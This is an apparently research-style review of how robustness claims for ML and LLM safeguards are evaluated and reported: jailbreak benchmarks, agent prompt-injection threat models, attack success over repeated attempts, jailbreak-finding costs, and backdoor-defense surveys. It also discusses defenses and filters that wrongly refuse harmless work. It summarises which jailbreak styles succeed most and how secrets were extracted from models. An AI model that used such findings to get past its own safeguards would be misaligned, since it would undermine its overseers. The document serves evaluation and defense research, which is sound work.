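The MLCommons benchmark assumes the same narrow attacker for every system, one who sends a single text prompt, sees the response, and knows nothing about the system's internals or standing instructions. Maple and colleagues note that this excludes, among other things, conversations, images, tools and any adaptation to earlier responses. They tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak methods. The average share of harmful answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% with the rewritten requests.

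Even this limited attacker can choose the best method, so that average is a poor estimate of the risk. Role-play and template attacks produced harmful answers 35.7% of the time, while encoding tricks and small alterations did so less than 15% of the time. Three of the eight models gave fewer harmful answers under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues can't yet say whether those models recognized the attacks or misunderstood them, or whether the judge misread the answers.

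MLCommons also keeps the attack prompts and code secret from everyone except authorized reviewers, to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training on the test. This is a reasonable precaution, but it conflicts with the 2019 guidelines' recommendation to publish attack code, and most readers have to trust the consortium.

The June 2026 agent protocol, by Narisetty, Kore and colleagues at the company LaunchSafe, concerns defenses that check an agent's actions instead of trying to recognize malicious text. These defenses must protect the integrity of actions such as payments and the confidentiality of data the agent can reach. The protocol treats the developer's instructions and the user's messages as trusted sources of text, and web pages, emails, files and tool results as untrusted ones. The attacker controls at least one untrusted source, knows the defense and adapts to it, but can't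 alter the model's weights or the checking program.

This protocol comes closest to a complete threat model, but it doesn't specify how many attempts or how much computation the attacker gets. It also excludes harm caused by text alone, such as an injected document that makes a summary misleading. It trusts the user's messages, which it acknowledges can be a mistake because an attacker may trick a user into pasting hostile text.

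| | *SoK* | MLCommons | Agent protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden outcome | 100 harmful requests | 264 harmful requests in 11 categories | Unauthorized actions and leaks |
| Judge | Named in every result | One judge, with published error rates | A check of the agent's actions |
| Attacker's knowledge | Depends on the attack | None of the system's internals | The whole defense |
| Attempts and turns | Queries recorded; one turn | One prompt, one turn | No limit stated |
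| Main omission | Which untested attacks the claim covers | Attackers who adapt or try again | Budgets, and harm through text |

Narisetty and colleagues applied their protocol to Progent, a defense that checks each tool call against a set of rules. With a small open model as the agent, Progent reduced the standard attack's average success rate across three applications from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed specifically for Progent succeeded less often, averaging 2.6%. It beat the standard attack in one application but fell well behind in another. An attacker who chose the better attack for each application would average about 4.8%. The result is encouraging for this kind of defense, though LaunchSafe builds products on the same approach. The evidence is also limited, because an adaptive attack weaker than a standard one hardly tests the defense, as Narisetty and colleagues largely concede.

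### Benign tasks and wrongful refusals

A language model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0%. The counterpart of clean accuracy is therefore the defended model's performance on harmless tasks and how often it refuses them. Hong and colleagues measured both, and the table gives their results for four defenses on multiple-choice questions. Prime Guard needs access to the weights, so they tested it on a different group of models from the other three.

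| Defense | Harmful answers under attack, without and with the defense | Change in accuracy on harmless questions | Change in refusals of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | 26.5% → 2.7% | −60.6 points | +68.0 points |
| Back-translation | 26.5% → 4.6% | −78.5 points | +5.3 points |
| SmoothLLM | 26.5% → 22.8% | −2.8 points | 0.0 points |
| Prime Guard | 37.9% → 6.9% | −4.0 points | +1.2 points |

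The output filter looks best when judged only on harmful answers, but it reduces accuracy on harmless questions from 89.2% to 28.6%. It is a crude baseline that relies on a list of forbidden phrases, so a better filter would probably reduce accuracy less. Back-translation, which reconstructs the user's request before the model answers it, reduces accuracy even more but hardly raises the refusal rate. The model still answers, but usually wrongly, so counting only wrongful refusals would miss the drop in accuracy.

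The measured effect of a defense on harmless tasks also depends on which tasks are tested. Prime Guard lowers scores by four points on multiple-choice questions but by 10 to 12 points on tests of following detailed written instructions. Authors should therefore test the kind of work the system will do, which for an agent means measuring how many tasks it completes. Under attack, the small agent completed 27.1% of tasks with Progent, down from 45.2% without it, and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. An operator whose agent mostly reads harmless text also needs the completion rate without an attack.

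MLCommons does not measure performance on harmless tasks in its jailbreak benchmark, but Maple and colleagues advise readers to consult capability scores as well.

Refusals can come from the model or from a separate filter, and users experience both. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model with two sets of safeguards. According to its summary, Mythos 5.1, the version with more permissive safeguards, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional filters that still block some harmless work in areas such as cybersecurity. A Fable 5.1 customer therefore can't use a low refusal rate for Mythos 5.1 to estimate how often the whole system will refuse.

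### How institutes and developers report attacker effort

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recommends starting with the claim. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, ideally with the attackers considered and any assumptions.
2. Describe the planned safeguards.
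3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders either producing or reviewing some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks keep appearing.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and justify the decision.

The first step corresponds to the threat model in the 2019 guidelines. The fourth has no real counterpart there, because a paper describes a fixed defense, while a company's product and its attackers change. The institute is less strict about openness than the guidelines. It accepts that developers may keep commercially sensitive details from some parties, and sees value in publishing a redacted version of the justification.

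*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) applies these principles to an imaginary AI assistant. Experts on the relevant threats write a set of harmful requests that covers representative paths to harm, and a red team tries to get the assistant to fulfill them. The red team must have at least the means of a novice attacker. This ties the evaluation to a particular attacker, but a test designed around novices does not show what an expert could do.

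Some developers now report results by number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down prompt injection results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. A single figure would have hidden both the difference between settings and the effect of repeated attempts.

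A statement that nobody found an attack should also include the number of testers, their skill and the time they spent. According to the summary of the September 2026 card, Anthropic has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. That could follow from a long search by experts or a short one by beginners.

Timm and colleagues measure an attacker's effort in dollars. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks on each of four leading models, counting a jailbreak as successful if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. On xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 succeeded, at an estimated average cost of $58 to find each one. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 succeeded, at an estimated $278 each. When experts assembled 500 jailbreaks by hand from the same components, 385 succeeded on Grok and 231 on Gemini.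 A threat model should therefore specify the attacker's skill as well as the budget.

Timm and colleagues found no working jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so they report a minimum cost of finding one instead. With no successes in 1,000 tries, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. The minimum also applies only to attackers who search the same way. The study left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which might find a jailbreak for less.

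## What conferences, benchmarks and standards bodies require

The 2019 guidelines are advice, so authors can ignore them unless a conference, benchmark or regulator requires compliance. Some conference rules overlap with the guidelines, but most of these concern reproducibility in general. Rules written specifically for robustness claims are much rarer.

### Code and artifacts

The large machine learning conferences encourage authors to share the code, data and trained models behind a paper, which conferences call "artifacts". The USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer security conference, requires authors to share their artifacts or explain why they can't.

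| Conference | Sharing code | Who looks at it |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Encouraged | Reviewers, if they choose |
| ICML 2026 | Encouraged, and availability counts in the decision | Reviewers, if they choose |
| ICLR 2026 and 2027 | Encouraged | Reviewers, if they choose |
| IEEE S&P 2026 | Strongly encouraged for accepted papers | A committee, for artifacts that authors submit |
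| USENIX Security 2026 and 2027 | Required, unless the authors justify an exception | Reviewers, then a committee |

NeurIPS requires every paper to include a checklist of 16 questions and rejects papers without one before review. One question is whether the paper provides open access to its data and code. The accompanying instructions should contain the exact command and software environment needed to reproduce the results, which is close to the installation guide and one-line script that Carlini and colleagues wanted. But authors may answer no. According to the NeurIPS template, "Papers cannot be rejected simply for not including code", unless the code is central to the contribution.

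NeurIPS requires some reasonable way to reproduce a result, and a clear description can be enough for a new algorithm. This is risky for a defense, because the description can omit a setting as important as beta in the AmI defense.

NeurIPS (2026) has stricter rules for its separate evaluations and datasets track, where authors must submit any new code with the paper, documented and in working order. A researcher submitting a new robustness benchmark there must therefore supply working code, but one submitting a new defense to the main track can leave it out. This seems backwards for security claims, because outsiders need the defense itself to attack it.

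ICML goes slightly further than the NeurIPS main track by considering "easy availability of code" when it decides on papers. ICLR encourages but doesn't require reviewers to look at supplementary material, including code, and has kept the same wording for 2027. A reviewer who never opened the code would have had little chance of finding the faulty line in Sabre's evaluation.

USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024) made sharing artifacts the default for the 2025 symposium. Once a paper was accepted, its authors had to make their artifacts available before the final version was due. For 2026, USENIX moved the deadline to paper submission so that reviewers could use the artifacts. Authors who withhold something have to explain why in an appendix. Acceptable reasons include licenses, harm to the people studied, and the danger that criminals will use an attack before defenses are in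 place.

For 2027, USENIX gives authors three extra days to upload their artifacts. After that, authors may not change them during review, so every reviewer examines the same code. A rule like this would have helped with Sabre, whose developers released new versions while Carlini was testing it. After acceptance, the symposium's artifact committee checks that the promised files are public. secartifacts' *Submission instructions* require a permanent archive such as Zenodo and do not accept GitHub or a personal website, where authors can alter or delete files.

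In its 2026 call for artifacts, USENIX also warns that its symposium will reject even conditionally accepted papers that withhold artifacts without a satisfactory reason. Slides from CSET, a workshop on security experiments, quote the chairs of the 2025 symposium as saying they rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions (14.7%) for breaking its submission policies. That figure covers every policy, including anonymity and page limits, so the number rejected over artifacts could be small.

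### What an artifact check can find

The USENIX committee must confirm that artifacts are available. Authors can also choose to have their code checked for whether it works and reproduces the paper's results. IEEE S&P also evaluates whether artifacts are available, work and reproduce the results.

None of these checks tests whether the paper's attack was strong enough. Rerunning the original attack on PixelDefend should give 46% accuracy again and count as a successful reproduction, although a stronger attack reduced accuracy to 9%. An artifact check is therefore useful mainly because it leaves working code that a later attacker can use.

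The same limit applies to automated checks. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* is a guide for AI agents whose task is to reproduce the major claims of every paper at the conference. This could quickly expose missing code and wrong numbers. For a robustness paper, though, an agent would have to interpret the claim as covering every permitted attack, then look for a stronger attack than those the paper tried. An agent that only repeats the paper's experiment could confirm a badly inflated accuracy.

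### Rules about robustness claims

USENIX has a rule for 2026 and 2027 that papers on machine learning security "should provide a threat model" that describes the attackers, the parts of the system they could attack, and how general and practical the attack is. A paper on robustness must also involve an adversary who deliberately tries to affect the system's performance, either arbitrarily or in a targeted way. Papers about robustness to random noise are out of scope.

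The USENIX rule covers part of what the 2019 guidelines call for. Its distinction between arbitrary and targeted effects resembles the one between untargeted and targeted attacks, and the word "practicality" should prompt authors to consider whether anyone would really attack this way. But USENIX does not explicitly ask what the attacker knows or how much the attacker may change. An author could satisfy the rule by describing a plausible attacker and still leave out the perturbation budget.

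The rule is also weaker than the symposium's requirements for artifacts. USENIX's 2026 call lists what papers "must" do to avoid rejection without review, and stating a threat model is not on the list. Reviewers can still object if a paper lacks one.

The NeurIPS checklist has no question about threat models or clean accuracy. The table compares the checklist, the USENIX rules and the admission rules for the RobustBench leaderboards with the five reporting items in the 2019 guidelines.

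| 2019 reporting item | NeurIPS checklist | USENIX Security | RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Only general questions about assumptions and limitations | Requested, without a list of what the attacker knows or may change | Fixed for each leaderboard |
| Code and models | Encouraged | Required or explained | Trained model goes to the organizers, who may not publish it without permission |
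| Clean accuracy | No question | No rule | Shown for every model |
| Success at rising budgets | No question | No rule | One budget per leaderboard |
| Attack settings | Test details for any experiment | No specific rule | One standard set of attacks |

A determined reviewer could use the general NeurIPS questions to press authors for a threat model. Authors have to say whether their claims match their results and how far those results should generalize. They should also identify strong assumptions and discuss what happens when those assumptions fail. The claim "Our model is robust to adversarial examples" falls short on all of these points. But the reviewer has to know that the attacker's knowledge and budget are the assumptions that matter, and an author who doesn't know this can answer yes to every question in good faith.

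Several questions on the NeurIPS checklist, such as those on proofs and on research with human subjects, apply only to some papers, and other authors answer "N/A". A question for papers that claim robustness could work the same way, and might ask for the threat model, the clean accuracy, and the accuracy under attack. NeurIPS covers all of machine learning and its form is already long, but this question would add only one line for most authors.

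### RobustBench and its admission rules

RobustBench has more control over robustness claims than a conference does because its organizers fix the threat model in advance and themselves run AutoAttack on the defenses. On its CIFAR-10 leaderboard for L-infinity attacks, for example, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, may change each color value by up to 8/255, and succeeds with any wrong label.

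A new entry needs a public paper and a trained model. Developers must share the model with the organizers but don't have to make it public, and outsiders can't attack a model that stays private. Developers can get a temporary entry without sharing the model if they run AutoAttack themselves, but the leaderboard marks the result as unverified and the organizers may remove it later. This is a reasonable compromise for listing new results quickly. With the developers' permission, the organizers publish many models in a form that researchers can load with two lines of code. The collection had more than 80 models in 2021.

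*RobustBench* also sets out three restrictions on the defenses it accepts:

- The model must in general have usable, nonzero gradients. Otherwise attackers need methods that work less well or that someone has to design for the particular defense. One of the excluded designs is thermometer encoding.
- The model must give the same output each time it receives the same input. Random choices make gradients noisy and weaken standard attacks. They also make robust accuracy harder to define, since a model may label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.
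- The model must not run an optimization procedure while it classifies an image. Computing gradients through such a procedure is very difficult or extremely expensive.

The organizers say that uncertified defenses that break these restrictions often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust. No standard attack works reliably on all of these defenses, so each would need its own adaptive attack. The organizers chose reliable results over openness to every kind of defense. They concede that this could bias the leaderboard, and say they will lift the restrictions if reliable standard tests for the excluded defenses appear.

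The bias affects what readers can conclude from the ranking. In 2021 the best entries for small perturbations were all variants of adversarial training, but the rules exclude several of its main competitors. Randomized defenses can't be listed, although the organizers acknowledge that they can provide real robustness and even certificates. Detectors that reject suspicious images are also excluded, because the benchmark requires a classifier that scores every class. The leaderboard is therefore good evidence about which form of adversarial training works best, but much weaker evidence that adversarial training is the best kind of defense.

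Developers can also adapt their defenses to a fixed attack, deliberately or by trial and error. The organizers therefore invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and use the results to update the column for the lowest known accuracy. They also built a warning into AutoAttack after testing a model whose developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy to 18.5%. Much of that drop came from Square Attack, the one black-box attack in the set, which was suspicious because white-box attacks should do at least as well. When the organizers ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%.

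AutoAttack now warns users whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level the white-box attacks reached. As of 2021, only this model had triggered the warning. The check takes little compute and tests for one known problem, but a defense that stops all four attacks equally would pass it.

Before RobustBench, a website called robust-ml.org collected claims about defenses along with evaluations by outsiders. Because the site ran no attack of its own, it didn't need to exclude unusual defenses, and outsiders could in principle design an attack for each one. But according to *RobustBench*, people submitted evaluations too rarely for the site to give a full picture of the field. A claim could stay on the site without anyone having attacked it. RobustBench's standard attack guarantees at least one independent test for each verified model, but the benchmark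 covers a narrower range of defenses.

Keeping such a list current has been difficult too. The organizers wrote in 2021 that a leaderboard is useful only if it reflects the latest advances. The four leaderboards for small perturbations then had 101 entries in total. They have grown since, but the newest models Bunzel found there in 2026 were two years old. The ranking is still a convenient source of tested models, but someone with a better defense today may not find the closest competing defenses there. Language models have no equally established equivalent, although the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark also uses a fixed attacker and runs its own tests.

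### Why reviewers miss weak evaluations

Most defenses reach readers through conference review instead of a leaderboard. In a February 2020 post, Carlini tried to explain why leading conferences kept accepting defenses that others could break. The basic problem is that evaluating a defense is hard, especially for researchers who are not used to thinking like an attacker, and judging someone else's evaluation is even harder.

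There were also too few qualified reviewers. Carlini estimated that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had each recently received between 50 and 100 papers proposing defenses. With so many, some were likely to go to people with no experience of evaluating defenses. Suppose a conference receives 75 broken defenses, and its reviewers have a 95% chance of catching each one. The conference would still accept about four of them on average, and the chance that it accepts none is only 2%.

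Authors had little reason to attack their own work seriously. Someone who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it is left with a negative result, which conferences seldom accept. Strong attacks take time, and Carlini thinks people find it hard to spend that time when nobody requires it and a successful attack would mean losing the paper. He doesn't accuse anyone of running a bad evaluation on purpose.

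He was most concerned that, as far as he could tell, a defense paper had to claim very high accuracy in every threat model to get accepted. Good papers with narrower claims were rejected, although realistic restrictions on the attacker are normal in computer security. If he is right, peer review discourages authors from stating a precise threat model, because doing so draws attention to the attackers they left out.

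This explanation is plausible, but Carlini presents it as his impression and gives no figures on rejected papers. The claim about scope has at least one clear exception, since ICLR accepted the 2018 defense that claimed only 16% accuracy. It is also hard to blame only machine learning reviewers, because IEEE S&P, a security conference, accepted two papers with impossible robustness results.

The incentives are better for people who break other researchers' defenses. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, for example, won an ICML award for doing so. Such attacks help correct the record, but usually only after the defense is published, and authors who find flaws in their own defenses get no similar reward.

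NeurIPS has since made some changes that address Carlini's complaints, whether or not they were a response to him. It tells authors in its checklist that it will instruct reviewers not to penalize honesty about limitations. The 2026 main track has a category for negative results, though NeurIPS (2026) warns that it expects a high bar for these papers. An author who breaks their own defense can now submit the failure, but probably has to explain something new about why the idea didn't work. A paper that reports a successful defense is still likely to be easier to publish.

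NeurIPS has also added a track for reproducibility studies. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* accepts work on claims published since 2025, including failures to reproduce them, once the journal TMLR has accepted the study. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes negative results as no less valuable than confirmations. A stronger attack on a defense published since 2025 could qualify, because the track also covers whether claims generalize beyond the original experiments. USENIX, by contrast, invited replication papers for 2025 and 2026 but will not accept them for 2027.

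Better access to code could do more than any of these categories to ease the shortage of expert reviewers. AI agents have broken some published defenses for a few dollars each, so a conference could run automated attacks on every submitted defense before review begins. A successful attack would give a reviewer without special expertise something concrete to ask about. These attacks require working code submitted with the paper, but the main tracks at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR still make submitting code optional.

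### The EU AI Act and technical standards

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets legal requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It uses "robustness" to mean resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and treats adversarial examples and the poisoning of training data as cybersecurity issues. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks, and the measures must suit the circumstances and risks.

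Article 15 does not require a stated threat model in the sense of the 2019 guidelines. It does not list attacker goals, knowledge and capabilities, and it sets no perturbation budget. This is understandable in a law that covers many kinds of system, because a budget of 8/255 would mean nothing for a program that reads job applications. Providers still can't sensibly choose measures that suit the risks without considering who might attack, and the Act separately requires a risk management process.

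The Act's requirements for reporting accuracy go further. A system's instructions for use must state its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and under Article 13 they must also give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested. This comes close to requiring providers to report clean and robust accuracy together, but the Act doesn't prescribe either measure. A provider could report 95% accuracy on ordinary inputs and describe its security tests only in general terms. Whether that is enough will depend on regulators and on the technical standards that support the Act.

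The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing those standards. Once the EU has formally recognized one, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The standards could therefore make Article 15 much more like a reporting checklist. However, they are late. They were due in April 2025, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, partly because the standards weren't ready. Most of those duties were due to apply from August 2026. The proposal set final dates of December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

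Among international standards, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) comes closest to addressing robustness claims as researchers understand them. It describes how to use formal methods to prove properties of neural networks. Such a proof has to cover a specified range of inputs, which corresponds to the perturbation set. Because the proof holds for every input in that range, it needs no assumptions about what the attacker knows. The standard therefore suits certified accuracy, but most defenses have no certificate. For these, NIST's taxonomy offers a common vocabulary for describing the attacker, though authors and companies don't have to use it.

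## How far authors follow the guidelines

Most conferences leave reporting largely to authors, so the only way to learn how many follow the guidelines is to check published papers. Several teams have done this, but they examined different kinds of papers and used different definitions, and none covered all five reporting items from 2019.

### The thirteen defenses of 2020

Reporting was good for the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented in 2020. In every case, the developers published their code or supplied it on request. They also claimed white-box robustness within a limit on some Lp distance, so critics knew what an attacker was allowed to know and change.

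Most of the developers had also tried to break their own defenses. Tramèr and colleagues imply in their abstract that all thirteen teams had attempted an adaptive attack, but they write "almost all" in the introduction, and Carlini counts three papers without one. In each of the remaining ten, a better attack reduced accuracy below the published figure. One common shortcut was to reuse, unchanged, an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defense. A survey that only records whether a paper contains an adaptive attack would count this as following the advice.

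According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Each figure comes from a small group of papers that researchers had chosen to attack. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The thirteen defenses are not a random sample either. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS that clearly illustrated some idea, and took only one per idea. They reported on every defense they selected, so they did not leave out any that survived their attacks. But thirteen papers are too few to estimate how common code release was. If only 80% of all defenses had available code, there would be a 5% chance that all thirteen in a random sample had it. Developers may also answer a request from well-known researchers more readily than one from a student.

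Results at several budgets were less common, as the 2020 comparison of 22 robustness papers showed.

### Security tools that use machine learning

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, looked for ten common mistakes in 30 papers from four leading security conferences. Two reviewers read each paper independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. Before discussion, the reviewers' agreement was 0.832, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. They found that more than half of the papers had an inappropriate threat model, at least partly. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) gives the share as 60%, or 18 papers.

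For this figure, Arp and colleagues counted papers that ignored attacks on the learning system itself, not papers that failed to state a threat model. A paper on a malware detector, for example, would count if it never addressed whether malware authors could alter their files to fool the detector, even if it described those malware authors in detail. The reviewers did not count a problem if the paper's authors had narrowed their claims to allow for it.

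The 30 papers are also a poor test of whether authors follow the 2019 guidelines. They present tools that use machine learning to find malware, network intrusions or software flaws, not defenses against adversarial examples. Most were written before the guidelines existed and could not have followed them. The count is more useful as evidence of what security researchers did before then.

Some of the judgments are open to dispute. Arp and colleagues asked 135 of the examined papers' authors for their views, and 49 replied. On average across the ten mistakes, the respondents agreed with the findings 63% of the time.

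### 183 backdoor defenses

The largest review of defense papers, a November 2025 *SoK* by Abad, Krček and colleagues, examined 183 papers on defenses against backdoors. A backdoor is behavior that an attacker hides in a model during training and later activates with a trigger, such as a small pattern that makes the model label any photo "truck". Two of the papers describe popular older defenses that the team added for comparison. The other 181 came from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025, and all but four appeared in 2020 or later, when their authors could have read the 2019 guidelines.

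Those guidelines are about adversarial examples, but most of the reporting items also apply to backdoors. The attacker still has goals, knowledge and a budget, but the budget is now the share of the training data that the attacker may alter. Clean accuracy means the same thing in both settings.

About 80% of the papers released code. The table shows three other results separately for the 133 papers from AI conferences and the 48 from security conferences.

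| What the paper included | AI conferences | Security conferences |
|---|---|---|
| An adaptive attacker | 55% | 67% |
| Attack success rate | 65% | 80% |
| Clean accuracy | 48% | 39% |

Overall, 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker. Security researchers usually assume that attackers know the system, which may explain the higher share at security conferences, but with only 48 papers, the twelve-point gap could easily be due to chance.

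The 58% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, where Abad and colleagues write that researchers "almost never" test defenses against attackers who know about them. Perhaps they apply a stricter standard in the introduction and count every attempt in the percentage, but they do not explain the difference. They also write in the introduction that over 73% of defenses were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, but in the conclusion that 73% were tested only on those datasets. They do not report how often their coders agreed. They describe their spreadsheet of results as public, which would let others check the counts, but until someone does, the percentages are best treated as approximate.

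Abad and colleagues recorded how much the attacker and defender were assumed to know and what share of the training data was poisoned, but they do not report how many papers stated a complete threat model. They found that authors had no common standard for the attacker's budget. Most often the attacker could alter 1% or 5% of the training data, but in about one paper in ten the attacker could alter 20%. Authors also often tested dated attacks. The newest of the five they tested most often was from 2021.

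### What the clean accuracy count misses

Across the two groups of conferences, only about 46% of the backdoor papers reported clean accuracy, even though it is one of the easiest items on the list. Some of these papers had less reason to report it, because their defenses never change the model and so can't lower its accuracy.

Some backdoor defenses remove a backdoor by changing the model's weights, which can damage its ordinary performance, so their developers need to report clean accuracy. Others check a finished model for a backdoor or search the training data for poisoned examples. Checking a model doesn't change its accuracy but can produce false alarms, so the useful figure is the share of harmless models flagged.

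Suppose 60 of 100 papers present removal methods and 40 present detectors, and 46 of the removal papers report clean accuracy. If all 40 detector papers report false alarms, then 86 papers report how much their defense harms performance on clean inputs, but if none of the detector papers do, only 46 papers report it. Counting only clean accuracy would give 46% in both cases.

Abad and colleagues break down these measures by type of conference but not by type of defense, so the share of papers that really omit the cost is unknown. Papers at security conferences more often used less common measures, possibly because more of them proposed detectors, and this could also explain why those conferences did worse on this item.

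The study also counted how many papers discuss what the defense does to a model with no backdoor, and detectors complicate this count less. Most papers did not discuss it, although the share that did has grown over the years, and some of the information is vague. The omission matters because a defense applied to every downloaded model will mostly run on harmless ones.

In the team's own experiments on CIFAR-100, the four undefended networks averaged about 80% accuracy when trained on unpoisoned data. The defense I-BAU reduced this to about 40%, and another, AIBD, reduced it to 3.6%. When 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, the attack success rate with AIBD was 0.0%, so a paper that reported only this number would make a nearly useless model look safe. Abad and colleagues used each defense's default settings, and its developers could probably have gotten better results by tuning them.

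### Released code and working code

The 80% for backdoor defenses counts papers with available code, whether or not that code runs. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether code runs for 744 papers that used machine learning, from the same four security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Much of the team then did a similar study, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), on all 2,009 papers from four smaller security conferences between 2013 and 2023.

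| | Machine learning papers, leading conferences | All papers, smaller conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with released artifacts | 40% | 29% |
| Artifacts that ran | 44% | 35% |
| Papers whose results the team reproduced | 8% | 4% |

In both studies, the team spent at most an hour getting each artifact to run. Someone who wanted to attack a particular defense would try for longer, so these figures understate how much of the code is usable. They are still discouraging, and they are consistent with AutoAdvExBench, whose team could reproduce only 46 of 211 defenses with public code.

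The difference between 40% and 80% does not measure how much defense authors improved. Neither study is limited to defenses, and the older papers come from a time when fewer authors shared code. The backdoor papers are newer, mostly come from AI conferences, and often use standard public images, which makes their experiments easier to release.

The 2019 guidelines also call for trained models. In the 2023 study, only 17% of the released artifacts included one, which is about 7% of all 744 papers. The guidelines call for attack settings as well. As a rough parallel, Olszewski and colleagues checked whether papers described the settings of the models they trained, and found a full description in 312 of the 744 and none in 267.

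Some of the released files were of little use for checking results. One repository contained more than 70 files without instructions, and its main program was entirely commented out. One paper claimed a gain in performance, but its code only printed "DONE!". In the 2025 study, Olszewski and colleagues also found 56 broken links and a repository that promised instructions soon but had last changed in 2020.

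The word "artifact" can mislead readers into expecting code. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) collected 1,892 artifacts from papers at the four leading security conferences between 2023 and 2025, and 504 of them, more than a quarter, contained no source code. Data or documents can still be useful, but readers can't run an attack on them.

A conference badge doesn't guarantee that outside researchers can easily reuse a paper's code, as they would need to when testing a defense against a new attack. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* examined 97 artifacts from which independent evaluators had already reproduced a paper's key claims. According to ISI's *Even verified cybersecurity research artifacts can be hard to reuse* (2026), the study found "significant room for improvement".

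### Language models and agents

For language models, the available counts cover how authors describe the tested system more than how they describe the attacker. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, with two reviewers for each paper. In 53 of them (73.6%), the authors did not identify the tested model precisely enough for someone else to use the same one. None of the papers discussed this problem.

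A name such as "GPT-4" covers several versions, so it is not precise enough. Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key, told them not to reveal it, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it from each version. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts and another in 16.1%.

Models that people run on their own computers have a similar problem. Distributors often compress them by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantization). In one distributor's copies of CodeLlama 7B, the attack success rate was 18% without compression and 70% with two-bit weights. Two researchers could therefore both attack "CodeLlama 7B" correctly and report very different results.

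Authors can't always specify exactly which model they tested, since companies change their models without changing the name. They can still give the exact version where one exists, or the date of the test. For a downloaded model, they can name the file and its level of compression.

Evertz and colleagues did not record whether papers stated a threat model. Only a little more than half of the 72 papers were about the safety of language models or attacks on them. The rest used language models for tasks such as finding flaws in software. The 73.6% therefore covers language model research in security generally, and the share among defense papers could be higher or lower.

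In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) analyzed 22 studies of attacks on agents in detail. Seven of the studies evaluated a defense. The other fifteen did not necessarily break any guideline, because a paper that presents an attack doesn't have to test a defense against it. Baek and colleagues point out that their count does not show whether the attackers in those seven studies adapted to the defense. Their sample also can't show how often researchers release code, because they included only studies with at least some public material.

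The 2025 re-evaluation of twelve language model defenses can't fill this gap, because they were not a random sample.

### Filling in the checklist

An author can also answer every question on a checklist without giving readers the intended information. Learning to learn (L2L) is a form of adversarial training in which a second neural network learns to produce the adversarial examples. An appendix to the L2L paper goes through the 2019 checklist, so readers can compare the developers' answers with the five reporting items.

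| 2019 reporting item | Answer in the L2L appendix |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The defense has no detector, no denoiser and no masked gradients, and the model is unaware of how the attacks work |
| Code and models | No entry |
| Clean accuracy | "We reported." |
| Success against budget | A reference to a figure |
| Attacks | A reference to a section of the paper |

The first answer describes the defense instead of the attacker. It leaves out whether the attacker wants a particular wrong label, what the attacker knows, and how far the attacker may change an image. The remark that the model is unaware of the attacks describes the defender's knowledge rather than the attacker's knowledge, which the guidelines call for.

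Some of the missing information is elsewhere in the paper. One results table is labeled "white-box", and two figure captions give a budget of 0.031. The developers evidently made choices about the attacker but did not recognize them as the threat model. A reader can piece the threat model together from these details, but the item was meant to make that unnecessary.

A short answer is sometimes enough, such as a reference to the right table for clean accuracy. The appendix also contains substantive checks. The developers ran an attack on CIFAR-100 at budgets up to 1 and found that it eventually succeeded on every image, as it should. They also confirmed that random search and attacks transferred from other models were weaker than their white-box attacks.

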